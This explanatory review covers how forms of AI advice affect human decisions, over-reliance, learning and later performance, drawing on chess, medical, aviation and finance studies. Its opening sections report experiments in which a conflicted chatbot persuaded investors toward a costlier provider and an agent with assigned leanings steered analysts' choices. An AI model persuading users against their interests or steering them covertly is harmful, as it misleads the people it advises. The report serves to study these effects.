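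In another version, the chatbot appeared to come from the investor's bank, which had a disclosed interest in the choice. Another participant played the bank and earned a bonus if the investor followed the chatbot. This change did not significantly affect how much the chatbot influenced investors. Disclosing a conflict of interest may not help people much if they still can't work out which provider is cheaper.

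Human advisers who earned a commission also swayed people toward both good and bad choices, but less than the bank's chatbot did. The chatbot increased good choices by 9.9 points more than these advisers when both promoted the better provider, and reduced them by 13.6 points more when both promoted the worse one. People who worked as financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's influence but did not match it.

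The reason for the chatbot's advantage is uncertain. The chatbot exchanged about as many messages as the human advisers, used similar arguments and gave a clear recommendation about as often. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, and the ratings accounted for a considerable part of the gap. But GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's side, so its ratings may have favored its own style.

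Neither this experiment nor the one with analysts had a group that got the same recommendation in one line, so they show that people follow an AI that argues for an option, but not that the conversation makes them follow it more. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, people who talked with the AI switched to its answer less than half as often as people who only read its explanation. That AI invited objections and accepted good ones, while Greubel and colleagues' chatbot was meant to promote a provider. The effect of conversation probably depends a good deal on what the designers have told the AI to do.

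### Why following a lean is not the same as over-reliance

Investors who took the worse provider because the chatbot recommended it were over-relying on it, since a short calculation would have shown that the advice was wrong. The analysts, however, were choosing between two reasonable options, and neither counted as an error. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* gives the example of measuring productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost. An analyst who thinks both measures are acceptable loses nothing by letting the agent choose.

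In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that researchers can attribute poor decisions to bias only if they gave participants the information a perfectly rational person would need to identify the right decision. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find biased behaviour, only 10 met this standard in at least one of their conditions. The analysts' choices had no right option, so the 86% rate can show influence but not bias.

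Most analysts chose the option that the agent was randomly assigned to argue for, such as harvest per hectare, and most would have chosen the other option if the agent had been assigned that one. If the merits had decided the matter, analysts would have tended towards the same option whichever one the agent favoured. The analysts who switched may still have had good reasons, since the agent could have raised a point they had missed, but the random assignment weakens this defence. Each analyst heard a sound argument for one side and too little for the other, so it remains unclear whether they would have resisted the agent's influence if it had put both cases equally well.

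The larger risk arises when many people use the same agent. Huntington-Klein and Pörtner (2025) gave 146 research teams the same causal question and the same data. When the teams had few constraints on their methods, the middle half of their estimates of a policy's effect spanned 3.1 percentage points. This spread is useful to anyone who has to act on the results, because it shows how much the answer depends on choices that reasonable people make differently.

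An agent that leans toward certain options would hide part of that spread. Suppose two analysts each make four choices between two options. If they choose independently and have no general preference, they make the same four choices about 6% of the time. If both use an agent with the same lean and follow it on 86% of choices, that rises to about 33%. A cooperative that hired both could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation, when much of it came from the agent. The cooperative could not rely on the analysts to warn it, because most of them presented the agent's arguments without saying where they came from.

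The researchers deliberately gave the agent strong preferences in the experiment, and an ordinary agent may have weaker ones or none on a given question. For some of these choices, an agent that knew more about the client could also tell which option was better. Harvest per hectare suits a cooperative that is short of land, while one that is short of money would be better served by harvest per unit of cost. If the agent asked which was scarcer, it could give a reason for its recommendation that the analyst could check with the farmers.

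## How does each kind of advice affect the decisions that come next?

Experiments on AI advice usually score people only on the decisions the AI advised them on. These scores are not enough when one decision affects the next or when the AI isn't always available. For example, today's treatment changes what a patient needs tomorrow, and a doctor who normally reads scans with AI may have to work without it when the system goes down.

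Advice can affect a person's later decisions by making her concentrate less or learn less. It can also change the problem she faces, since following the advice may put her in a situation she doesn't understand.

In an invented example, a doctor gets 95% of advised scans right when the AI names the diagnosis and 85% when it only flags the scan for careful reading. She concentrates less after a named diagnosis, so on each unaided scan that follows she is 3 percentage points less likely to be right than after a flag. A study of the advised scans alone would miss this lapse and show the named diagnosis 10 points ahead. If the lapse lasts for two scans, the total loss is 6 points and the named diagnosis is still better overall, but if it lasts for five, the loss is 15 points and the flag is better.

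### Action and attention signals in chess

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues looked for this kind of lapse in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries. The players ranged from amateurs to elite professionals, and 36 held official master titles. Chess suits the question because engines' advice is almost always right, so any harm is unlikely to come from bad advice.

Each player played full games under three conditions. In some games the AI gave action signals, which revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others it gave attention signals, which marked the same moments as important but suggested no move. In the remaining games the players had no help. The researchers describe the results in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*

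| | Signalled move | Moves that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Action signal | Larger improvement, with quick decisions | More mistakes and slower decisions |
| Attention signal | Smaller improvement, with more thought | Stronger play |

Poulidis and colleagues call the decline after action signals the "uncharted waters" effect. They think that telling players which move to make interrupted their thinking and reduced their effort, which left them unprepared for the next position. One participant admitted that they got lazy and trusted the signals without calculating.

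Even so, players did better with either kind of signal than with no help. Action signals helped more, even for expert players, who got over 70% as much benefit from attention signals. Less experienced players got less out of attention signals. It's unclear how much of their initial gain players later lost, because the article doesn't report the size of the decline or specify whether the 70% refers to the signalled move or the whole game.

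Near-perfect advice is also the best case for action signals. Suppose an expert gains 10 points from a right action signal, loses 10 from a wrong one and gains 7 from an attention signal. Action signals are then better only if they are right more than 85% of the time. This assumes that attention signals remain just as useful when the system is less accurate, but a system that misjudges moves would probably also misjudge which moments are critical.

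When an attention signal leads a player to think longer about one move, less time is left for later ones. *A check for rational inattention* (2024), a study of millions of online chess moves, found that highly skilled players divide their time well between current and later moves, but less skilled players spend too long on individual moves. An attention signal that slows a weak player further could make this worse. In the experiment by Poulidis and colleagues, however, play improved after attention signals, so the extra thought was probably worth the time.

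### When the best move is poor advice

The decline after action signals may have a cause besides reduced effort. A chess engine selects the move that is best if equally good moves follow it. A weaker player who makes that move may reach a position she doesn't know how to play. After an attention signal, she chooses her own move, so she probably has some idea of what to do next.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that advice should allow for this. The table gives an invented example.

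| | Win rate with perfect play afterwards | Win rate as this player continues |
|---|---|---|
| Move A | 90% | 50% |
| Move B | 80% | 65% |

An engine would recommend A, but this player wins more often with B. A study that scored only the advised move would count A as correct and B as a mistake.

The same problem can arise in medicine. One drug may work best if someone tests the patient's blood every two days, while another is slightly less effective but needs no tests. For a patient who lives far from a clinic, the second drug may be the better recommendation.

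Narayanan and colleagues measure the value of advising a move as:

benefit = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the player's expected result if she plays on from position s without advice. Q(s, a) is her expected result if she plays move a and then continues without advice. If the player in the example would win 55% of games without advice, recommending A lowers her win rate by 5 percentage points and recommending B raises it by 10. So A, the objectively best move, is worse for her than no advice. If the AI can advise only once in a game, it should choose the position and move where Q(s, a) − V(s) is largest.

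This changes if the AI also supplies every later move, because the player would then play perfectly and A would win 90% of the time.

Explaining the plan behind the move might help in the same way. Suppose a player who chooses A wins 90% of games when she finds the right follow-up and 30% when she doesn't. Her overall win rate of 50% means she finds it a third of the time. If an explanation helped her find it more than about 58% of the time, A would become the better recommendation. Narayanan and colleagues did not test explanations, so this advantage of richer advice remains a guess.

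To estimate how people would continue a game, the researchers trained a model on 256 million positions from online games, including players' ratings so that it could imitate different skill levels. They compared three moves in 500,000 positions: the one the person had played, the one the engine Stockfish recommended, and the one their model predicted would work best for a player of that rating. The model's choice did best at every level in simulated games. Its advantage over Stockfish was over 2% for players rated 800, who are beginners or weak club players, and about 0.3% for strong players rated 2400.

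The advantage also depended on how often the AI advised. The model's moves were better than Stockfish's for simulated players rated 800 even when the AI intervened on half of all moves, but for those rated 2400, only when it intervened on up to about 5% of moves. With more frequent help, Stockfish's moves worked better because the AI could supply the good follow-up moves they required.

Twenty people then played a total of 600 games. The researchers chose 100 starting positions in which their model predicted that its own move would improve results by at least 20% over both Stockfish's move and a typical human move. Participants took over after one of the three moves and played against a computer that imitated a person of similar strength.

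Among players rated below 2000, the model's moves led to significantly better results than either alternative. At the lowest skill level, their lead over Stockfish's moves was more than 35%. The model had predicted a difference among the strongest players, but there was none, apparently because it underestimated how well they could follow up Stockfish's moves.

These large gains come from positions chosen to produce them. In ordinary positions the simulated gain was at most about 2%, so an engine's best move is usually good advice. The experiment also assumed that people would play the recommended move. A real player might reject a move she didn't understand, which could help or hurt her.

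The design does provide some evidence about the "uncharted waters" effect. These players took over after the move had been made, so they couldn't have stopped thinking because the AI chose it for them. Yet weaker players did worse after Stockfish's moves than after moves suited to their skill, so difficult positions can hurt later play without any loss of effort. Researchers could find out how much each cause contributes by repeating the experiment by Poulidis and colleagues with action signals that recommend moves the player is likely to handle well. If later play still declined, reduced effort would be the more likely explanation.

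### Do people learn from the advice?

Advice can also affect decisions long after a game or shift has ended, if people learn from it. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this in three experiments on nutrition choices. In the first, people saw a simulated AI's recommendation and an explanation before they chose. In the second, they chose first and then saw both. The AI's help improved people's decisions in both experiments, but they did not learn from it.

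In the third experiment, people saw an explanation without a recommendation and had to work out the answer themselves. They made better decisions and also learned. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people had to think about the explanation because it came without an answer they could accept.

Studies of immediate accuracy would miss this reason to withhold recommendations. In Benk and Miller's experiment, for example, withholding the recommendation slowed people down without improving their accuracy. If the extra effort helps people on later cases, it may be worthwhile for someone in training, but it would be much less useful to someone who makes such a decision only once.

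The second experiment matters just as much to designers who use cognitive forcing. People who answer first may still give little attention to the explanation that follows, so reducing immediate over-reliance doesn't guarantee that they learn anything.

In a longer experiment, Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani, who also worked on the chess signals, followed more than 200 chess-club students through 12 weeks of training. Poulidis writes in *Research platform overview* that the students played against an engine matched to their level. All of them received the same alerts, but one group also had a button that revealed a move. The students with the button improved by 30% and the others by 64%.

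INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes students who could press a button to turn an alert into a recommendation about what to do. They used the button more over time, even though they knew they relied on it too much. Warning them about over-reliance would therefore probably have done little. Limiting when they could see the recommendation might have been more effective.

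Students who could reveal moves on demand learned less than the other group, but both groups improved, so the experiment doesn't show that students lost any skill they already had. Because neither group worked without AI, it also doesn't show whether those students learned less than they would have with no AI.

Studies of school and university students have found similar effects. Edutopia's *How AI Vaporizes Long-Term Learning* (2025) describes research with about 1,000 high-school students in which ChatGPT could raise test scores but ultimately undermined learning and retention. PsyPost's *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it* covers another randomized experiment, in which students' performance changed significantly when they lost AI support. Students given both AI and self-monitoring checklists did not do significantly better than those given AI alone.

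People can also use AI to build skill. Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI Competing Against Humans*, found that training with chess computers improved players' performance. The computer plays the opponent, so a player can try different moves and see how a competitor would probably respond. She gets plenty of feedback but still makes every decision herself. University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* reports that after strong AI programs for the board game Go became available, players also made better moves, especially early in the game, when uncertainty is greatest.

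These results are compatible with the poor learning in the chess-club experiment. A player who can press a button to reveal a move doesn't need to choose one and see what follows, as she would with a training partner. A junior doctor might get similar practice from software that lets her diagnose old scans and then shows her the biopsy results.

### Lost attention or lost skill?

A person may do worse after AI help stops because she has stopped concentrating, in which case she should recover once she realises that she is working alone. She may instead have lost some of her skill and need practice to regain it. Or she may never have developed the skill, which is the best explanation for students who learn less while the AI gives them answers.

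The best-known evidence on lost skill is the Polish colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviewed, in which doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points after AI came into routine use. This is a large fall for doctors who already knew how to do the job, but a change in the mix of patients could explain it. For example, if doctors tended to use AI for higher-risk patients, the remaining patients would have had fewer growths to find.

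Even if the doctors did get worse at unaided examinations, the study doesn't show that they lost skill. Colonoscopy software marks suspected growths on the screen, and doctors used to those marks may search less actively without them. The study also didn't test whether detection would recover if doctors went back to working without AI full time.

The marks are also more like attention signals than full recommendations, because they show the doctor where to look and leave the diagnosis to her. The good results for attention signals in chess may therefore not carry over to a system that provides them for months. A chess player who sees an occasional alert still has to find the move, while a doctor who sees a mark on every suspected growth may gradually leave the searching to the software.

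A fall in unaided performance has to be weighed against the improvement when doctors use AI. In the randomized trial that Sánchez also describes, AI raised detection by 14.4 percentage points. If unaided detection fell by 6 points, a clinic would still find more growths overall as long as it used AI in more than about 29% of colonoscopies. The two figures come from different groups of patients, so this threshold is only a rough estimate. The fall matters little if a clinic always has the software available, but it matters more if the clinic's doctors also work at a hospital without it.

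So far, the evidence is strongest for effects that appear soon after the help. The decline after action signals occurred within a single game, although difficult positions may explain part of it. Randomized experiments also indicate that students learn less when they can get answers on demand. The evidence that experienced people permanently lose skills is much weaker. Microsoft (2025) noted in its review of generative AI in education that there were no long-term data on learning outcomes.

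A better test would randomly assign experienced doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have everyone work without it. Researchers would measure accuracy on the first day without it, after a week and after several months. They would also need to tell the doctors clearly that the software was off, because a doctor who missed a growth while waiting for the software to mark it could appear to have lost the skill to find it herself.

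## Which kind of advice suits which person and situation?

Long before language models existed, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared advice that names an action with advice that only describes the situation. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, they tested both on 27 pilots who flew simulated landing approaches in icing conditions. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make the problem worse.

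Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 approaches. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was but not how to respond, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The aids were sometimes wrong.

Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who were developing the icing system, report that the displays were right 70% of the time. Pilots stalled the aircraft 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. At those rates, an aid that is right 70% of the time would lead to stalls about 39% of the time, which is worse than no aid. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to do as well as no aid.

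These stall rates combine the two displays. Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information did more harm on the command display than on the status display, and more harm when the type of icing was unfamiliar. They conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. This standard is stricter than the break-even calculation implies. A command display that was wrong once in a thousand approaches might still prevent more stalls than a status display, because pilots also make mistakes when they work out the response themselves.

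Bragg and colleagues suggest using command displays when pilots must act immediately, and status displays when there is more time or a wrong action would have very severe consequences. But a stall close to the ground is both urgent and dangerous, so this guidance doesn't settle which display to use. A designer would need to compare how often hurried pilots choose the wrong response themselves with how often they follow a wrong command.

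### When automation fails

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found a similar trade-off in other kinds of automated work. As automation took over more of a task, people performed better while it worked but worse when it failed and they had to take over. The losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions, which is roughly the difference between a status display and a command display.

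That last finding rests on very little data. Nine of the experiments measured how people performed their main task after a breakdown, and only two of those compared automation that analysed information with automation that chose actions. In a breakdown, the automation stops and the person has to do the work herself, so the result is more relevant to a hospital whose software goes down than to a doctor who receives a wrong diagnosis.

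Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the studies in the meta-analysis were reasonably chosen, but doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in a complex workplace. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should derive design principles from what they observe in complex settings.

### When the AI is stronger than the person

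Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. On average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. It also did worse on decisions than on creative tasks such as writing.

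People may still have done better with AI than without it, but adding a person's judgement to a stronger AI often lowered accuracy.

Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with online participants on 952 questions from eight sources. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions, while the participants' majority answer was right on 49.9%. When the researchers combined the two by choosing an answer based on how confident the model and the participants were, accuracy rose only to 69.3%.

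Participants were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions. A perfect method of choosing between their answers would have reached about 78% accuracy, but the method used achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain. The model's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong, so it was a poor guide to when people should take over.

The participants' majority answer was more accurate than the model on only one source, a test of detecting deception, where it scored 83.3% against the model's 81.7%, a difference of one question out of 60. However, the participants were not specialists, and many of the questions required expert knowledge.

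### Which conditions matter?

How much people should rely on an AI system can vary greatly with the question. GPT-5-mini correctly answered 98% of short factual questions, but only 19% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Participants could reasonably have accepted every answer to the factual questions. On the exam, their own majority answer was right only 12.5% of the time, so rejecting the model's answers would not have helped much. When the person and the AI are both this likely to be wrong, the most useful advice may be to consult a specialist.

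Whether an AI's answer is worth checking depends on how long the check takes and how much a mistake would matter. Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time, and a three-minute check catches half of its errors without leading the user to reject any right answers. Checking 100 answers takes 300 minutes and prevents 2.5 errors, or two hours per error. That is worthwhile for a drug dose but not for a restaurant booking. If the advice includes the relevant line from a source and the check takes only 30 seconds, the time falls to 20 minutes per error.

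The maze experiments support this reasoning, but evidence from more realistic tasks is less consistent. In those tasks, written reasons often just made people agree with the AI more.

An error does less harm if the user can undo it, but she also has to notice it in time. A driver who follows wrong directions may find out within minutes, while someone who chooses an unsuitable pension may not notice for twenty years. A quick answer is therefore safest when mistakes are easy to spot and correct. The evidence on stakes is mostly indirect. Small payments combined with feedback made people better at rejecting a chatbot's wrong answers, but results with only a few cents at stake can't show how people behave when a decision is permanent.

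When time is short, people may not be able to use a fuller answer. In the alien-treatment puzzles, seeing the recommendation first saved hurried players time without clearly lowering their scores. The recommendation also has to come early enough, and in the simulated trauma cases it usually came too late.

Expertise affects both how much a person needs advice and how well she can resist wrong advice. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, and expert chess players benefited more from an alert without a suggested move. But experts can still struggle with particular cases, as the pilots did with unfamiliar icing, so designers should measure people's accuracy on the actual task instead of relying on job titles.

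The choice is harder for a novice, who has the most to gain from an accurate answer but is the least able to notice a wrong one. If she only needs the decision made, a recommendation from a reliable AI may serve her best. If she is learning to make such decisions herself, an explanation without the answer may be better, even if she makes more mistakes at first.

Finally, the user may know something that the AI doesn't. In the hiring experiment, seeing the AI's reasoning made people agree with it slightly more often, even when they had a rating that the AI lacked. A longer answer doesn't solve this problem unless the AI uses it to show what it has considered or to ask for what is missing. There is fairly strong evidence that people fail to give chatbots important details, but much less evidence that clarifying questions lead to better final decisions.

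| Condition | Favours a directive recommendation | Favours context-rich advice | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy on this kind of case | Well above the user's | Similar to or below the user's | Fairly strong, but many tests had unusually high error rates |
| Cost of checking | Checking is as hard as solving the problem | The user can check a reason quickly | Moderate and inconsistent across tasks |
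| Time available | Seconds | Enough time to read and check | Moderate, mostly from simulations |
| Stakes and reversibility | Mistakes are obvious and easy to undo | Mistakes are severe, hidden or permanent | Weak and mostly indirect |
| User's expertise | A novice who needs a reliable answer once | An expert, or someone in training | Mixed |
| Facts only the user has | None that could change the answer | One that could change the answer | Moderate for the problem, weak for clarifying questions as a solution |

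Some situations can call for both speed and context. A doctor in an emergency may have only seconds to act, even though the patient has an allergy that isn't in the records and a mistake can't be undone. A short recommendation could still help the doctor if it includes the one fact to check, such as "Give penicillin unless allergic."

### What changes as models improve?

Many of the experiments used simulated advice or models from the GPT-4 era. Newer models can be much more accurate on the same questions, as the July 2026 retest of the film questions showed, so results from older models may exaggerate how often people need to override a current model.

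A person who disagrees with an AI needs to know which of them is more likely to be wrong. For a yes-or-no question, if the person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a and their errors are independent, the chance that the AI is the one in error is:

(1 − a)·p / [(1 − a)·p + a·(1 − p)]

The table gives this chance for two people.

| AI's accuracy | Person who is right 80% of the time | Person who is right 95% of the time |
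|---|---|---|
| 85% | 41% | 77% |
| 95% | 17% | 50% |
| 99% | 4% | 16% |

The more accurate person should trust her own answer over the weakest AI's. But if she disagreed with an AI that is right 99% of the time, even she would be wrong about five times out of six. If a less accurate person and the AI tend to get the same cases wrong, that person has even less reason to trust their own answer when the two disagree.

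This calculation assumes that a person knows only her own answer and the two accuracy rates. Someone who knows that a patient is allergic to the recommended drug should reject the recommendation however accurate the AI usually is. As models improve, a general feeling that the AI is wrong becomes a weaker reason to override it, but a specific fact the AI lacked can still be decisive. Such gaps would be easier to find if the AI listed the facts it relied on.

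Rarer errors may also be harder to catch, because people have less reason to expect them. Experiments in which the AI is wrong in a quarter or half of cases can't show how often people would notice a mistake that appears once in a hundred. A doctor who reads 40 scans a day would see about two such mistakes in a five-day week, too few for her hospital to quickly measure how often she catches them. The hospital could add scans with known diagnoses and deliberately wrong AI advice, then tell her the correct diagnosis before she acts on the wrong advice.

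A more accurate model can lead to fewer mistakes even if people become less careful. Suppose an AI is wrong in 15% of cases and a doctor catches 40% of its errors. She then misses errors in 9 of every 100 cases. If a better model is wrong in only 3% of cases, she can miss errors in at most 3 of every 100, even if she stops checking altogether.

This comparison counts every error equally. If the remaining errors are the most dangerous, fewer mistakes could still do more harm. And if thousands of doctors use the same model, a rare mistake can affect many patients before anyone notices the pattern.

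### Systems that choose how to help

Since no form of advice is best in every situation, an AI system could choose the form case by case. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built such a system using reinforcement learning, in which software learns from past results which actions lead to the highest reward.

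People had to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. For example, Daniel wants to become more flexible and lose weight, and the choice is between a set that includes pilates and yoga and one that includes running and rope skipping. Before each question, the system takes five things into account:

- whether the user scores high or low on Need for Cognition
- whether the right choice depends on exercise intensity, the person's goal, safety or a medical condition
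- whether the AI's recommendation is right
- how well the user has done so far on questions of the same type
- how well she did on three questions without help at the start

These make 64 possible situations. In each one, the system can give no help, show an explanation without a recommendation, show both, or offer a button that reveals both. It chooses the option with the highest expected reward, where:

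reward = (1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later without help

λ sets how much weight the system gives to what the user learns, from 0, where only the current decision counts, to 1, where only the learning counts.

The researchers trained the system on data from 142 people, who each answered 24 questions with randomly chosen forms of help. That gave 3,408 decisions across 256 combinations of situation and help, an average of about 13 per combination. With so little data, some of the system's choices may reflect chance, which makes the tests on new participants important.

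The version designed for accuracy tended to withhold help when the AI was wrong and to show a recommendation with an explanation when it was right. The version designed for learning more often gave people low in Need for Cognition an explanation alone or the button for requesting help. These people rarely pressed the button, so many of them got no help when it was available only on request. People high in the trait were more than twice as likely to press it.

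### What the trials found

An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the first test in detail. The test involved 316 people and an AI that was right on 71.4% of the questions. People with the accuracy version made significantly better decisions than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. With the accuracy version, people high in Need for Cognition got 75% of their answers right, which was better than both the AI alone and the 59% they got right when they worked alone.

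The second test, with 964 people, also compared the system with explanations alone and with a random mix of help. The accuracy version did better than all of these. Learning was harder to improve. In the first test, people low in Need for Cognition learned more with the learning version than with the accuracy version, but not significantly more than people who always saw recommendations with explanations. The second test found no significant difference in learning between the two versions.

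In the first test, explanations alone also led to more over-reliance than the other forms of help, probably because they revealed the AI's answer indirectly. For example, "Pilates supports flexibility goals" points to the set that contains pilates, even without a label saying that the AI recommends it. Removing a recommendation may therefore do little to encourage independent judgement if the explanation still makes the answer obvious.

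The trials compared the system with only a few alternatives, so they support a narrower claim than the one in a 2026 news item from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), which presents the system as more effective than any other type of AI support in use today. In the trials, the researchers also told the system whether the AI was actually right, a simplification that Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The news item instead describes the system as considering how confident the AI is.

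This is a major limitation because, with only two options, a system built with information about when the AI is wrong could recommend the other option and be right every time. In ordinary use, a system would have to estimate when the AI is likely to be wrong, and Xu and colleagues' results show that a model's confidence can be an unreliable basis for that estimate.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the system withheld help on every question the AI got wrong, and people got 59% of those right. If they got 75% right overall, they must have got about 81% right when they saw correct advice. Now suppose the system can't be sure when the AI is wrong, and withholds 80% of the wrong advice but also 20% of the right advice. If people get 35% right when they see wrong advice, their overall accuracy falls to about 70%, slightly below that of the AI alone.

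### Other ways to adapt advice

A system could also adapt to how much time people have. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues point out in *Adaptive interventions for both accuracy and time in AI-assisted human decision making* that some forms of help save time but increase over-reliance, while others reduce over-reliance but take longer. They propose choosing the form of help according to the question and the user. For example, an emergency doctor might see recommendations immediately for routine cases but have to give her own answer first when the AI is less reliable.

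An exploratory analysis in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people develop different strategies for using AI depending on which forms of help they saw earlier. A system that learns to choose among forms of help from data on people who received them at random might therefore work less well once users are used to its choices.

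*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* describes Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about a user and learns which form of support suits her as she makes decisions. This could remove the need for a personality questionnaire, but the tool needs feedback on whether her decisions were right, which can be slow or impossible to get outside a quiz.

Another approach is to ask people only about the parts of a problem where the AI's confidence is low. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide difficult questions into smaller ones, answer them, request human input when its confidence was below 80%, and then combine the answers. Accuracy was higher than that of people working alone by 25 percentage points on questions about long documents, 18 points on the expert exam and 10 points on questions that required searching for facts. Accuracy in detecting deception did not improve,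 perhaps because dividing a conversation into separate claims makes it harder to judge the speaker's intentions. Each of these results comes from a small number of questions, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

An AI can also remove some options and leave the final choice to the person. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI* (2025) tested this with 1,600 people who played 16,000 rounds of a game about controlling wildfires. The system learned how much choice to leave the players. Players did about 30% better with the system than without it, and over 2% better than the AI alone.

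This is complementarity with a stronger AI, which Vaccaro and colleagues found to be unusual. Narrowing the options may have prevented players' worst mistakes while leaving them room to improve on the AI's choice. The lists of sepsis treatments left physicians free to choose anything and did not clearly improve their decisions. But removing options is riskier in a hospital than in a game, because the AI might rule out the only treatment that suits a patient with an allergy that isn't in its data. Doctors would need to be able to see why an option was removed and restore it.
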